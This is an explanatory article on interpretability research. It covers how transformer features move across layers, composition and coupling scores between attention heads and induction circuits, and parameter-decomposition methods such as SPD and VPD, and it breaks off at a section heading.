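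Researchers can even choose the directions before training. Oskin trained models so that the first half of their layers would be perpendicular to the output and the second half aligned with it. When only the training loss encouraged this arrangement, 2 of 8 runs produced a usable model. Adding a fixed random rotation halfway through the layers raised this to 7 of 8, and a simpler rotation that only swaps coordinates and flips signs worked in 9 of 9. Model quality was about the same across 25 runs with 13 different rotations. In a further set of runs, models used random axes that Oskin had drawn before training, and predicted slightly less well.

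The success rates also suggest that such a rotation makes training more reliable than usual, but the difference between 9 of 9 and 5 of 9 could easily be luck. If the rotation had no effect, a difference at least that large, in either direction, would occur about 8% of the time. All of these results come from one architecture at 125 million parameters. The late answer matches J-lens results from a far larger model, but nobody has yet repeated the experiments on value vectors at that scale.

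### One feature or several?

Inflection is decodable in every layer. An early layer might write it once into the residual stream, which carries it to the end. Later layers might instead keep rewriting it in new directions, or several layers might compute it independently from the text. The curve of probe accuracy by layer would look the same in all three cases, because researchers train a new probe at each layer. Testing an early layer's probe on a later layer would be more informative, because that probe works only if the direction has stayed the same.

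In the middle layers of Oskin's models, concept directions turned by about 29 degrees from one layer to the next. They turned together, so a single rotation, calculated without using the concepts, predicted their new positions well (R² of 0.93, against 0.76 for assuming no movement). After a 29-degree turn, a direction has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with its original position. After five such turns in unrelated directions, the similarity would fall to about 0.51.

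Because the residual stream doesn't turn features by itself, a layer has to add a vector half as long as the feature to turn it by 29 degrees while keeping its strength. This vector removes a little of the old direction and supplies the new one. It is therefore only partly right to say that features are "carried along". Every layer changes the feature, but the operation is the same for all features and doesn't require the layer to recompute whether the word is plural.

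Crosscoders mostly assume an answer to this question, because they give each feature one strength for all layers. Two layers that independently detect French would therefore usually appear as a single feature with two directions. SAEs can instead count one feature several times. If a French feature persists through six layers, six SAEs may each list it, adding six to the count. The 540 features of Andrylie and colleagues average 36 per language, and some of those may be repeats of the same feature.

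When Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues inserted only the part of a concept outside the J-space, the model occasionally still reported the concept. In the swap experiment, this effect disappeared when they held the concept's J-lens directions at their original values in all layers. Later layers had apparently been reconstructing the concept from other traces and writing it into the J-space, so removing a feature at one layer doesn't guarantee that it stays removed.

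In one Anthropic experiment, replacing "France" with "China" in the J-space changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency, so all four answers depended on one shared representation. In another, replacing "Spanish" with "French" while the model read a Spanish passage changed the language it named, and changed the famous author it gave from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. It evidently had at least one other representation of the language that the swap didn't affect. A probe for "this text is Spanish" could succeed by detecting either representation, so its accuracy wouldn't show which one the model was using.

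## How do weights in different layers pass features to one another?

Suppose a head in layer 3 writes a feature to the residual stream. A neuron in layer 9 can respond to it directly only if the neuron's read direction overlaps the head's write direction. The dot product of the two directions is the virtual weight between them, so researchers can tell from the weights alone which components could affect one another.

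Some overlap between the directions neurons use is unavoidable. Elhage and colleagues give the example of layer 25 in a 50-layer transformer, where the earlier layers together contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and so do the later layers. That many directions can't all be at right angles, so a measure of overlap is useful only when compared with the value expected by chance.

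### Three ways for one head to affect another

An attention head reads the residual stream through its query, key and value matrices, so an earlier head can affect it in three ways. Q-composition changes the later head's query, K-composition changes the keys it compares with that query at each earlier token, and V-composition changes the information it moves. In V-composition, if one head moves information from token 3 to token 7 and a later head moves it from token 7 to token 12, the pair acts like a single head that moves it from token 3 to token 12.

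The best-known example of K-composition is the induction head, which continues a repeated sequence. In an example from Barez and colleagues, the text so far is A B C A B, and the model should predict C. The steps are:

1. At C, a head in an earlier layer attends one token back and writes "the previous token was B" to the stream. This is a previous-token head.
2. At the second B, the induction head's query matrix reads the current token, B.
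3. Its key matrix reads what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at C matches the query.
4. The induction head attends to C, and its value and output matrices raise the score of C.

Step 3 works only if the induction head's key matrix reads from the directions the previous-token head writes to. The mechanism doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so it also works on repeated sequences of random tokens.

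Elhage and colleagues measured such connections with a composition score. For K-composition it is

‖QᵀK·OV‖ / (‖QᵀK‖ ‖OV‖)

where Q and K belong to the later head, O and V belong to the earlier one, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Q-composition uses the transpose of QᵀK, and V-composition uses the later head's own OV product instead. In a two-layer model without MLPs, the score connected a previous-token head to the induction heads. A software bug had hidden other connections in the published diagram. The corrected version shows that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

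### The coupling coefficient

Wang extends the composition score to any component that writes to the stream and any that reads from it. If W is the write matrix and R the read matrix, the coupling coefficient is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

For two neurons, R is a single row r and W is a single column w, so C is |r·w| divided by the product of their lengths, which is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them. In a stream of width 768, the average of C² for random directions is 1/768, so a typical C is about 0.036. A cosine of 0.5 is about 14 times as large.

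GPT-2 small has this width, and its neurons form 623 million pairs in which one neuron is in a later layer than the other. If their directions were random, the largest C would be about 0.22. Wang found 2,066 pairs with a C of at least 0.5, or only about one in 300,000, and the largest C was 0.89. Most pairs have a C close to what random directions would give.

For larger matrices, C² is a weighted average over pairs of singular directions:

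C² = Σ pₖqₗ cos²θₖₗ

Here pₖ is the share of the reader's squared weight in its k-th input direction, qₗ is the share of the writer's squared weight in its l-th output direction, and θₖₗ is the angle between those directions. The chance level of C² is 1/d, where d is the width of the stream, whatever the singular values are.

The upper end of the scale varies more with the type of component. If two heads use exactly the same 64 dimensions and weight them equally, their overlap is perfect, but C² is 1/64 and C is 0.125. Two neurons with the same C would be nearly perpendicular, at 83 degrees apart. C reaches 1 only when both matrices have rank one, so it measures how concentrated the weights are as well as how well they align. It also ignores sign, so a neuron that activates a later neuron gets the same C as one that suppresses it equally strongly.

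### Narrow channels between heads

Whole-matrix scores had already proved hard to use in larger models. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied GPT-2 small on the kind of prompt that Franco and colleagues used, where "Mary" should follow "John gave a drink to". Earlier work had found that duplicate-token heads detect that "John" is repeated, inhibition heads steer attention away from it, and a mover head copies the remaining name. Merullo and colleagues found that pairs of these heads known to interact did not have reliably higher composition scores than random pairs.

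The team then used singular value decomposition to split each writing head's OV matrix into 64 rank-one terms and scored each term separately. In one inhibition head, a single term's score with the mover head was five standard deviations above average. A duplicate-token head had two such terms for its connection to the inhibition heads. Removing an inhibition head's highest-scoring term usually reduced the mover head's preference for the right name by 7 to 14%.

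A rank-one term writes along a single line, so Merullo and colleagues could replace a head's whole output with a chosen point on that line. Moving the point one way made the mover head avoid the first name, and moving it the other way made the head avoid the second, whatever the names were. The channel therefore carries a name's position in the text rather than the name itself. Swapping the channel's contents between matched prompts reduced the difference between the two names' scores by 97.5%, but changed the model's answer in only 35% of cases.

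With longer lists, three of these terms together formed a space with a separate region for each item. The regions began to break up at around nine or ten items, and the model also did worse on long lists. Moving the activations into the correct item's region raised accuracy on three-item lists from 64% to 86%. Because this intervention gives the model the correct answer's position, it shows that the channel controls which item the model chooses, but not that the model could do better unaided.

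The same method found no dominant term in the connection from a previous-token head to an induction head. This may be because that connection has to identify one token out of about 50,000, while the name task requires only a choice between two positions. Low-rank channels are only one of the ways heads are connected.

### Scoring every pair

Merullo and colleagues mostly started from heads with known roles, whereas Wang scored every possible connection in seven models: three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M, and Pythia models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Wang's communication map covers heads, neurons, embeddings and the unembedding. It contains 633 million pairs for GPT-2 small and 134 billion for Pythia-6.9B.

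The table shows the share of head pairs more than two standard deviations above and below chance, in that order.

| Model | K-composition | Q-composition | V-composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, untrained | 2%, 2% | 2%, 2% | 2%, 2% |
| GPT-2 small | 55%, 34% | 61%, 27% | 25%, 65% |
| GPT-2 large | 63%, 23% | 70%, 15% | 32%, 51% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55%, 14% | 52%, 12% | 27%, 50% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84%, 4% | 50%, 10% | 31%, 50% |

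In each of the seven models, 70 to 89% of the head pairs were far above or below chance, averaged over the three kinds of composition. For V-composition, most of these pairs overlapped less than random directions would. The reason is still unknown.

A pair can count as "far from chance" even when its C² is close to the chance value. For one pair that Wang describes, zero overlap would be 36 standard deviations below chance, so a C² only 6% above chance would count as far from it. The pair scored 15.7 standard deviations above chance, so its C² is about 1.4 times the chance value. The median for above-chance K-composition pairs in GPT-2 small is similar, at 16 standard deviations, though the size of a standard deviation varies between pairs.

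The structure forms in two stages, with head pairs above chance appearing first and pairs below chance becoming common later. After 1,000 of Pythia-160M's 143,000 training steps, 61% of head pairs were above chance for K-composition and 73% for Q-composition, while none were below. Pairs below chance became common between steps 1,000 and 4,000. For V-composition, the share of pairs below chance rose from 7% to 45% over that period and reached 63% by the end of training. Pythia-2.8B developed in the same order.

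### How far connections reach

Comparing trained weights with random directions is a weak test, because many components may share a few directions, such as those of outlier dimensions, without passing anything specific to one another. Wang therefore also compared each pair of heads with other pairs of the same kind and the same distance apart. In GPT-2 small, 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections stood out.

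These connections joined 6.4% of the head pairs one layer apart, 5.6% of those four layers apart and 12.5% of those eleven layers apart, so heads can be connected across almost the whole model. But the percentages don't show that coupling gets stronger with distance, because the threshold for counting a connection was set separately for each distance. If many pairs in neighbouring layers are strongly coupled, a pair at that distance needs a higher score to count. Compared with random directions, coupling was most common between heads in layers 2 to 6 and heads one to three layers later. Heads in layer 0 were an exception, as they were strongly coupled to heads in the last two layers.

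The score may also exaggerate long-range connections. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, found that it often ranks pairs of heads in widely separated layers highly and that standard ways of simplifying the weights change it substantially. They propose the projection kernel, which measures how much two heads' subspaces overlap and ignores how strongly each head uses each direction. The kernel is 64 for two identical 64-dimensional subspaces and about 5 for two random ones in a residual stream of width 768.

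One test compared how well the projection kernel and the composition score picked out the 36 heads in GPT-2 small with known roles, mostly from the name task. The projection kernel averaged 0.395 and the composition score averaged 0.265, where 1 is perfect. A random ranking would score about 0.25, because a quarter of the model's heads were in the set. Some high-scoring pairs outside the set may matter for other tasks, but a high composition score is weak evidence that a pair belongs to this circuit.

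### A community that supports induction

Wang ran a standard community-finding algorithm on the connections that stood out in GPT-2 small. The algorithm divided 133 of the 144 heads into five groups of 19 to 38 heads, each spanning at least eight of the twelve layers. One group of 30 heads contained all five heads that behave most like induction heads. A known previous-token head had the highest K-composition score with each of these five, although the map of connections used no information about what any head does.

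To test this group, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Because the tokens are random, the model can predict only the second block, which it does by induction. The drop in loss from the first block to the second, 12.4 nats per token in the normal model, measures in-context copying. The next table shows how much of this drop disappeared when Wang fixed the outputs of selected heads at their averages. Each control is the median result from five random sets with as many heads in each layer as the selected set.

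| Heads fixed | Number | Copying lost | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| Previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| The rest of the group | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| The group without its induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| The whole group | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

The fourth row is the best evidence for the map, because it doesn't depend on removing the heads already known to perform induction. The previous-token head and the 24 others account for only 15.4% when removed separately, but 72.9% when removed together, so each can apparently make up for much of the loss of the other.

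Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, found similar redundancy in two-layer models trained to match images with labels. Accuracy was about 98% whether the strongest induction head was the only active head in the second layer or the only inactive one. The connections were many-to-many, with three previous-token heads feeding into several induction heads.

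The ablation is less conclusive in some of the other models. In GPT-Neo, removing random heads from the same layers destroyed 97.1% of copying, nearly as much as removing the group. In Pythia-2.8B, the group contained 443 of the 1,024 heads, so a control matched by layer had to include 222 of the group's heads, and it destroyed 90.5% of copying. A control drawn only from heads outside the group destroyed 2.9%, but those heads were distributed differently across the layers.

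Neurons also contribute to copying, though no small set of them is critical. In GPT-2 small, holding fixed the 1,000 neurons most strongly coupled to the induction heads removed 19.5% of copying, compared with 0.1% for random neurons. Holding only the top 100 fixed removed less than 1%.

### Two directions that copying depends on

Wang also used the coupling coefficient to search for important directions in the residual stream. The method adds up a direction's squared coupling with every head's Q, K, V and O matrices, the embeddings and the unembedding. From the ten perpendicular directions with the highest totals, it selects the two that carry the most positional information relative to token information. GPT-2's position embedding matrix can be used for this comparison. Pythia has no such matrix, so the method can't rely on weights alone and has to estimate positional directions from activations.

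Removing these two directions from the stream before every layer, and before the unembedding, reduced copying by 82 to 96% in six models. The table compares this with removing the two directions along which the activations vary most. The second number in each cell is the increase in loss on ordinary text, in nats.

| Model | Selected directions | Directions of greatest variation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3%, +1.6 | 87.4%, +7.0 |
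| GPT-2 medium | 82.5%, +3.4 | 88.5%, +7.7 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8%, +1.3 | 86.6%, +3.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 95.8%, +8.1 | 42.0%, +3.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9%, +9.7 | 78.0%, +7.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5%, +8.6 | 84.5%, +8.2 |

Removing two random directions destroyed at most 3% of copying and raised the loss by no more than 0.2 nats. These results exclude GPT-Neo because even removing random directions destroyed 60 to 98% of its copying.

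The selected directions are therefore necessary for copying but not specific to it. Uniform guessing among about 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so an increase in loss of 8 to 10 nats leaves the Pythia models hardly able to predict text. A model that damaged would be expected to lose induction too. The GPT-2 results are more specific, though even an increase of 1.3 nats reduces the probability of the correct token to roughly a quarter of its previous value.

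### Possible and actual connections

A high C shows that one component could affect another, but not that it does so in any text. According to *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026), a head passes information between two tokens only if the tokens together activate a matching pair of singular vectors in its query-key matrix and an input direction of its value-output matrix, all with large singular values. If these conditions never occur together, the connection goes unused. A connection with a high C may also be an interference weight.

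Neuron pairs with a C of at least 0.5 tend to be active together. On ordinary text, the median absolute correlation between their activations was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This suggests that many of the connections are in use, but both neurons could instead be responding to the same earlier component. Changing the first neuron's activation and measuring the second's would distinguish these cases.

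Wang folds the fixed parts of normalisation into the weights, but not the division by the size of the stream vector, which changes from token to token. This division scales everything a component reads by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which writer connects to that component most strongly. However, it makes the strength of a path through several layers uncertain.

Rotary position encoding, which Pythia and other models use, causes another problem because it puts a rotation between the query and key matrices that depends on the distance between two tokens. Merullo and colleagues give this as one reason they couldn't calculate Q- and K-composition scores for such models. Wang's formula leaves the rotation out, so for Pythia it is exact only when a token attends to itself. Many current models also share keys and values between heads, though none of the seven models does. Yamagiwa and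 colleagues found that this sharing produces many tied scores, which makes it harder to identify the heads with the most connections.

Induction is also unusually easy to study. It has a simple definition, researchers can test it on random tokens, and it depends mostly on attention heads. In the two-layer, attention-only model of *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), only four subspaces of the residual stream are ever active, so researchers can calculate the attention scores for any input. Nobody has tested the map on factual recall, which depends much more on MLP layers. Nobody has tested the functions of the other four groups of heads in GPT-2 small either.

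## Can weight matrices be split into parts that each do one job?

Parameter decomposition learns the units it divides a model into, whereas neurons and heads come with the architecture and singular vectors come from a fixed calculation. It writes the model's weights as a sum of parts and trains the parts so that any one input needs only a few of them. The location of a computation is then a list of parts, which may cover a slice of one head or span several heads and layers.

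### More parts than dimensions

In the current methods, a part is a rank-one matrix uvᵀ, which reads the direction v and writes along the direction u. A weight matrix is the sum of its parts:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Unlike the terms of a singular value decomposition, the parts don't have to be at right angles to each other, and they can outnumber the matrix's rows.

In the toy model that stores five features as the corners of a pentagon, the matrix that squeezes the features into two dimensions has two rows and five columns, one per feature. Its singular value decomposition has two terms, each of which mixes several features. Splitting the matrix instead into five rank-one parts, each with one column of the matrix and zeros elsewhere, keeps the features separate. When only the second feature is present, the model needs only the second part, because the other four multiply inputs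 that are zero.

A weight matrix can be written as a sum of parts in infinitely many ways. Parameter decomposition looks for a sum in which each input needs as few parts as possible, and the other parts can be removed in any combination without changing the output. This last condition matters because the effects of different parts can cancel. Suppose part A adds 3 to a token's score and part B subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the score by 3, so both count as needed.

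The condition also rules out decompositions that give perfect predictions using parts that have nothing to do with how the model works. For example, one could invent a separate part for every training text, built to give the right output for that text, and count only that part as needed. Switching on some of the parts made for other texts would ruin the output, so this decomposition fails the condition.

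### From APD to SPD

Dan Braun and colleagues proposed the first method of this kind, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), in early 2025. Each APD part was a full set of weights for the whole network, so 100 parts took as much memory as 100 networks. For each input, APD estimated the importance of every part from gradients and kept the k most important. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists three problems with APD: it uses a lot of memory, researchers have to choose k beforehand, and gradients are often a poor guide to importance.

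Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) splits each weight matrix into rank-one parts and learns how important each part is for each input. A small network gives each part a causal importance g between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies each part by its own random number between g and 1, and trains the parts and the small network so that the model's output stays the same. A part with g = 1 is always kept whole, while a part with g = 0 can be scaled by anything from 0 to 1, so g can stay at 0 only if the output doesn't depend on that part. A penalty pushes the importances towards 0.

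Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on toy models whose correct split they knew or could work out. SPD recovered the five columns of the pentagon model almost exactly, while APD's columns were about 10% too short. Another model used 50 neurons to compute 100 simple functions. SPD split the matrix that feeds the neurons into 100 parts, one per function, and each part used several neurons. When the team divided the neurons between two layers, each function had parts in both layers.

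The one-layer model's output matrix was split into 50 rank-one parts, but the model needed all of them at once, so they acted as a single part of rank 50. One job can therefore take a group of rank-one parts, and finding the groups is a separate step. APD had split the same matrix into about 100 parts, probably because k was badly chosen.

### Two facts in GPT-2 small

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, adapted SPD to text. The original importance networks process one token at a time, so they can't rate the second "bank" in a sentence as more important than the first. Christensen and Smith let them attend to the other tokens. In a two-layer toy model trained on induction, the method found the expected circuit. The circuit used one part in each Q, K and V matrix except the last V matrix, where it used 11, probably because that matrix has to carry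 the identity of one token out of 128.

They then decomposed GPT-2 small on two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. Only 96 parts were active. In the first MLP layer, two parts were active only on pieces of Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Removing the directions for one athlete's name from the original model made that athlete's sport a much less likely prediction and had little effect on the other athlete. The model could still name Tiger Woods when the prompt asked for golf's most famous athlete.

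Christensen and Smith suggest that some facts originate in the first MLP layer. But a part that only recognises the name "Kobe Bryant" would behave the same way, because later layers can't retrieve his sport without that recognition. Asking the edited model about his team or birthplace would help distinguish the two explanations. With only two sentences to fit, training could also easily build a new circuit from parts that the original model doesn't use for those sentences. The researchers tried to reduce this risk by decomposing random subsets of layers at a time.

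### The five losses of VPD

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), a larger team led by researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire decomposed a whole language model with a method they call adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). They had found that removing parts at random is too weak a test, because a rare combination of removals can do great damage without affecting the average much. VPD therefore also searches for the most damaging combinations.

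A single large network computes the importance g of every part at every token. VPD then multiplies each part by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 0.3, the mask can be anything from 0.3 to 1. Let D(r) be the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the masked model. Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses.

The first keeps the sum of the parts close to the original matrix. If Δ = W − Σuvᵀ is the remainder and N is the number of weights, the loss is the average squared entry of Δ:

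L_Δ = (1/N) ΣΔᵢⱼ²

In VPD, the parts plus Δ add up exactly to the original weights. VPD treats Δ as an extra part with an importance of 0, so the masks can remove it.

Two losses test whether the predictions survive the removal of parts. One uses random values of r, and the other uses the worst values that a search can find:

L_random = D(r) for random r

L_adversarial = max D(r) over r

VPD searches by gradient ascent on r. A full search at every training step would be too slow, so VPD keeps the values of r from one step to the next and improves them three times per step.

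The fourth loss keeps the number of needed parts low. It adds up the importances of all parts, raised to a power p, and averages over the T tokens in the batch:

L_importance = (1/T) ΣΣ gᵖ

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the penalty when p = 2 but 0.16 when p = 0.4, so bringing small values down to exactly zero reduces the penalty much more late in training.

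The last loss discourages unrelated jobs from sharing a part. If s is the sum of gᵖ for one part over all tokens in the batch, the loss is

L_frequency = (1/T) Σ s log₂(1 + s)

where the sum runs over the parts. Suppose one part does two unrelated jobs, and the model needs each job on four tokens. Then s = 8 and s log₂(1 + s) is about 25.4. Two separate parts with s = 4 cost about 18.6 together. The importance loss is the same in both cases, so it wouldn't favour the split. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this formula partly by trial and error and aren't confident that it is the best measure of simplicity.

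### A language model in 10,000 parts

The model has 67 million parameters, four layers and six attention heads per layer, with a residual stream of width 768. The team trained it on The Pile, a large collection of text, and decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices but not the embedding or unembedding. The table gives the results by layer, with layers numbered from 0. A part is live if its average importance is above one in a million.

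| Layer | Parts available | Live parts | Parts needed per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| All | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

The first and last layers contain 72% of the live parts. In layer 1, the attention matrices have 15 live parts in Q, 48 in K, 226 in V and 97 in O, and the MLP matrices have the other 462. Each attention matrix had 512 or 1,024 parts available, far more than the number that are live, so these limits didn't cause the differences between the attention matrices.

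Fifteen rank-one parts add up to a matrix of rank 15 at most, whereas Q has 768 rows and columns. If the decomposition is right, most of what Q could respond to never affects the model's predictions. Q also has the fewest parts here, although it usually had the most outlier singular values in the counts of Dewage and colleagues. A plausible reason for the small number of parts is that this layer uses a few general rules for where to attend but moves many kinds of content. These part counts come from only one layer of one small model.

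Many parts respond to something recognisable. In layer 1, key part 218 responds to the word "it", value part 42 to conjunctions such as "and" and "or", and value part 178 to words about time. The team tested this by giving a language model several texts on which the same part was important, plus one on which it wasn't, and asking the model to find the odd one out. When they ignored importances below 0.1, the model scored about as high as it did for transcoders trained in the usual way.

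Some parts clearly do more than one job. One in the layer 0 MLP responds to female names and words about women, but also to various other contexts that seem mostly scientific. In some decompositions, parts seemed to do one thing when v·x was strongly positive and something unrelated when it was strongly negative, much like the gated neurons described by Shabalin and Piotrowski. The frequency loss was meant to prevent this.

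### Computations spread over attention heads

The Q matrix covers all the heads of a layer, so the write direction u of a query part has 768 entries in this model, 128 for each head. One part can therefore affect anywhere from one head to all six. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the length of each 128-entry piece in layer 1. Most query and key parts had weight in every head, and none lay entirely in one. The value and output parts looked similar.

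This is only weak evidence that the heads share a computation. VPD has no penalty for weight in a head where a part does nothing useful, and a query part can't affect attention without a matching key part. Let x be the stream at the current token and y the stream at an earlier one. In head h, a query part and a key part together add

(v_Q·x)(u_Q·Ru_K)(v_K·y)

to the attention score, leaving out a constant scale. Here u_Q and u_K are the pieces of the two parts that belong to head h, and R is the rotation that RoPE applies for the distance between the tokens. Take two-entry pieces and ignore R. If the query part has the piece (2, 0) in one head and (0, 2) in another, and the key part has (3, 0) in both, then each part is equally long in the two heads. But the middle factor is 6 in the first head and 0 in the second, so the pair affects only the first.

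The evidence is stronger for previous-token attention. Head 1 of layer 1 gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and several other heads in the layer also give that token a substantial share. The largest query part, q:316, is needed on 96.7% of tokens, and the largest key part, k:329, on 99.8%. Both have the most weight in head 1 but also a good deal in other heads.

The team computed the middle factor for every pair of query and key parts at each distance. In several heads, the factor for q:316 and k:329 was large at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones. When the team removed q:316 from the model, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query part made no visible difference. When they subtracted only the contribution of the q:316 and k:329 pair to the attention scores on individual texts,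 attention to recent tokens disappeared across the heads.

These interventions are good evidence that one pair of parts directs several heads to the previous token, though they measure attention and not the model's predictions. The heads don't seem to be simple copies of one another, because the directions they read at the previous token overlap about as little as random ones, or less. One head can read at most 128 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so using several heads lets the layer move more information. If GPT-2 small also uses several heads for this job, that would help explain why copying suffered so little when Wang removed a single previous-token head.

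Part q:316 also works with a second key part, k:119, which responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair makes heads attend to recent boundaries in the text, with head 4 reaching many tokens back and heads 0 and 5 attending only to nearer boundaries. The query part alone therefore does more than one job, but each pair comes close to doing just one.

Other parts are much more local. Query part 308 has nearly all its weight in heads 3 and 5. It is active on most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems", but this part usually matters only when "it", "there" or "here" comes earlier, because those words activate the matching keys. It is a crude detector and often makes a verb attend to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence.

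### Six parts or 150?

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The team looked for the smallest set of parts that keeps this prediction when random and adversarial masks remove the rest, and found a set of 150. In one of the strongest paths, the layer 0 MLP writes a feature for femaleness at "princess", and value and output parts in layer 3 attention move it to "lost". Removing that output part from the full model makes "his" the most likely word.

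Just six parts seem to be enough if the test only switches everything else off. They give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model does, and they still work when "lady" replaces "princess". But when an adversary can switch other parts back on, other pathways override the six parts and the probability falls below 0.0005, compared with 0.443 for the set of 150.

Circuit studies often set everything outside the circuit to zero or to its average simultaneously, so their circuits may be incomplete in the same way. However, Bushnaq and colleagues don't explain what most of the 150 parts do, and the drop from 0.586 to 0.443 shows that even this set is incomplete.

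### Rewriting one part by hand

A rank-one part is easy to edit because changing what it writes does not change when it responds. In the layer 2 MLP, six parts of the down matrix respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but little or not at all to the same character elsewhere. The team chose one of these parts and tried to make the model complete every emoticon with "o", for a surprised face.

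They replaced the part's write direction u with a multiple of the unembedding direction for "o", which I'll write as e after scaling it to length 1. The new matrix is

W′ = W − (u + αe)vᵀ

where α sets the strength. The minus sign is there because v·x is negative when this part responds, so the edit adds a positive amount of e to the stream. The model then gave "o" a high probability after the start of an emoticon.

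For comparison, the team trained LoRA adapters, which are small low-rank additions to a matrix, on the same task. An adapter trained on 10 examples changed the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon less than the hand edit did, but changed the rest of the text more. One trained on 947 examples changed both less than the hand edit did. The team used the part to find the training examples, so the adapters benefited somewhat from the decomposition.

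The edit confirms that the part responds to emoticons and that later layers use its output. The researchers picked this behaviour because it has a few dedicated parts, so the result doesn't show that most behaviours are this easy to change.

### How well do the parts describe the model?

The next table shows how well the model predicts text when only some of its parts remain. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

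| What remains | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded parts scaled at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Keeping only the parts that count as needed raises the loss by 0.23, which lowers the probability of the correct token by about a fifth on average. Most of a language model's training goes into the last small improvements in loss, so the reduced model could be missing many of the rarer things the original learned.

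Adversarial removal is more damaging. The predictions differed from the original by 0.83 nats after 20 steps of searching for bad masks, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts can therefore make the predictions much worse than guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens, which would give a difference of at most 10.8.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that no decomposition should have to pass a test in which an adversary can search without limit for the most damaging set of parts to remove. Suppose 10,000 unneeded parts each add 0.01 or −0.01 to a token's score at random. Their total is typically about 1 in either direction, but an adversary can make it about 50 by removing all the negative ones, even if each part is only harmless interference.

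The evaluation uses the same masks for all 128 texts in a batch, which makes it harder to exploit noise in any single text. The breakdown is therefore more worrying than the example suggests. Testing the worst masks on new texts would show whether the flaw is general or the masks are tuned to one batch. The researchers think a much more robust decomposition is possible, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

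The parts VPD finds also depend on its random start. When the team repeated VPD from different starts and matched each part with its closest counterpart, the average cosine similarity was 0.48 for write directions, 0.52 for read directions and 0.28 for whole parts. Before training, the averages were about 0.13 for single directions and 0.01 for whole parts. Transcoders trained layer by layer reached 0.81. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. If so, a count such as "15 parts in Q" could still be meaningful, but the identity of any one part would be partly arbitrary.

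VPD also takes a lot of compute. Based on its listed dimensions, the network that predicts importance has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It also uses tokens that come later in the text, which the model can't. The full method has so far been shown to work only on small models, and a model with dozens of layers may not split as cleanly.

### Transcoders and feature splitting

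Sparse autoencoders and transcoders suffer from feature splitting, which means they tend to replace a broad feature with several narrower ones when researchers allow them more features. A feature for French might become separate features for French recipes, French news and French poetry, even though the model treats them all alike. The number of features found then depends on how many the researcher allows, so researchers can learn little about the model from it.

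VPD should avoid splitting one part into several near-duplicates because the random masks can switch the unneeded ones back on. Suppose VPD split one French part into three that read and write nearly the same directions. A French text about cooking would need only one of them, but the masks would often add some of the other two, making the output too large.

The number of live parts, meaning those active at least once in a million tokens, supports this argument. VPD had between 6,500 and 7,000 live parts whether it started with half, one, two or four times the standard number of available parts. The number of live transcoder features, by contrast, grew almost in proportion to the number available.

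The team's comparison of directions is less convincing. They found that 57.0% of the features in a transcoder with 4,000 features had more than one match in a transcoder with 32,000, compared with 2.7% of parts between the smallest and largest versions of VPD. But a match required a cosine similarity above 0.5, and VPD parts from different random starts average slightly less than that, so many parts probably had no match and few could have had more than one.

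When used to replace the model's MLP layers, VPD raised the loss less than standard transcoders with as many active units. But some transcoders trained to preserve the model's final predictions, as VPD is, did better than VPD. One raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

Some of these transcoders were trained on the original model's activations, and others on activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. When the researchers gave the first kind inputs containing such errors, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. With VPD, the loss rose by 0.32 to 0.42 under every condition, which suggests that its parts depend less on compensating for one another's errors.

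### A cheaper way to split a matrix

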